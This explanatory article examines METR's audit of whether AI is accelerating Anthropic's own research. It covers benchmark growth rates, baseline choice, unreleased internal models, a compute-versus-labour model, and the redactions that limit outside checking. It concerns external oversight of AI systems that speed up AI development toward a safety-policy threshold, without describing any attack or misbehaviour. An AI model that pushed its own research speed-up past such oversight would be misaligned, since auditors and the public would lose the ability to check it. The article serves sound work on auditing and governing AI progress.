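METR estimated that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast, in points a year, after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a more intuitive version of the result, that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years before it.

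The acceleration ratio depends heavily on the baseline. If growth went from 15 points a year to 28.5, the ratio is 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and 18 points is the normal pace, the ratio is only 1.6. Infobae reports that METR raised the possibility of an unusually slow earlier period, as well as the concern that AECI may exaggerate progress because its tasks are easy to verify. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, notes that the estimate varies by more than the published interval when the method changes. METR's overall judgement therefore allowed a wider range than the index's interval, and it wouldn't be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3.

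The choice of baseline matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The speedup must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute. A ratio of 1.9 with this much uncertainty can't show by itself whether the company has crossed the threshold, and an unusually slow baseline would make the threshold look closer than it is.

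A public trend line includes a model only once its developer has released it. METR had scores for three recent internal models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022.

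The recent models matter because a single jump can look like a change in slope. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, and the usual pace otherwise. Telling the two apart requires scores from after the jump. If the pace had returned to normal, later models would lie on a higher line parallel to the old one. The internal models' scores kept rising faster than that, so METR's estimate of the acceleration rose when it added them.

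This is strong evidence against a simple jump, but it comes from only three models, which one company trained within months of one another. They probably share methods and training data, so one successful idea could have raised all three models' scores. OpenAI's private index gives only weak support for a general speed-up. It rises just 17% faster than Epoch AI's public index, according to the figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Even this small difference is uncertain because the two indices may have different units.

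Unreleased models also complicate the dates. Suppose a company usually releases a model three months after training it. If an analyst dates the old models by release and the newest ones by the end of training, 15 months of progress will appear to take 12, and growth will look 25% too fast. Using release dates throughout makes growth look too slow when a company starts to hold its models back for longer. A comparable series should date every model by the end of its training and list the release date separately.

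### What the audit could establish

Besides benchmark scores, METR saw records of training compute, efficiency gains, staffing and spending on agents, as well as internal surveys and documents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. This access let METR conclude with confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

METR is less certain about what caused the acceleration. Infobae reports METR's highly uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Methods, data and the organisation of research could all have changed in the same months, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR also had no comparison group, such as a similar laboratory whose staff worked without AI.

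Outsiders can at least check whether the numbers are consistent. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and didn't see the unredacted report, did this with a simple model in which growth in compute supplied 40% of the old rate of progress and better methods supplied the other 60%. If the total rate doubles while compute grows at the same pace, methods must supply 160% of the old rate, or about 2.7 times their old contribution. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

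The model then assumes that research labour and compute for experiments matter equally for finding better methods:

$$\text{progress in methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{compute for experiments}}.$$

If compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as effective, the square of 2 to 3. Cotra guesses that the necessary figure today is about 10, because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff reported working about 12 times as fast with the newest model, which is close to Cotra's figure, but these were informal answers in Slack, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. The calculation shows that a large speed-up of individual researchers is compatible with a doubling of overall progress, but it can't confirm the doubling because all its inputs are assumptions.

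### What redaction leaves to the reader

METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In return, METR could describe how much access it had, state that material was missing, and say whether a conclusion depended on it. So readers know where the gaps are but can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

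Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up their own research, which would increase the risks that concern METR. This is a serious reason to withhold information about methods, but a less convincing one for withholding old benchmark scores or the number of survey respondents.

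METR's judgement carries some weight even without the evidence, because METR is independent. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to models and tokens. METR has also criticised Anthropic. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. After the autumn investigation, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. METR's researchers hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

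METR depended on Anthropic for its material. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR collected data and did some of the analysis, and in a few cases the company declined to provide information it considered too sensitive. Employees can introduce errors without intending to mislead, for example by choosing which internal models to include. Members of METR's own team also disagreed about some of the evidence, according to Scripps News, so another team with the same files might have reached a different figure.

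An audit like this can replace public access for questions with a factual answer, such as whether training compute grew faster than before. It works less well when the answer depends on choosing a baseline or deciding how much each cause contributed, because competent analysts disagree on these choices. For such questions, Anthropic could give a second group the same files under the same confidentiality rules and let both groups publish their estimates before they discuss them.

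Anthropic has less reason to keep the index result secret than the explanation for it. It could publish each model's AECI score with its uncertainty and the date the model's training ended, so that anyone could fit the two slopes and try other baselines. It could keep the names of the internal benchmarks confidential and let reviewers verify the scores. It could publish details about what caused the speed-up after a fixed delay, once they were less useful to competitors. OpenAI has published figures on its agents' success without an outside review of the underlying tasks, so it could begin by letting an outside reviewer regrade a random sample of them.
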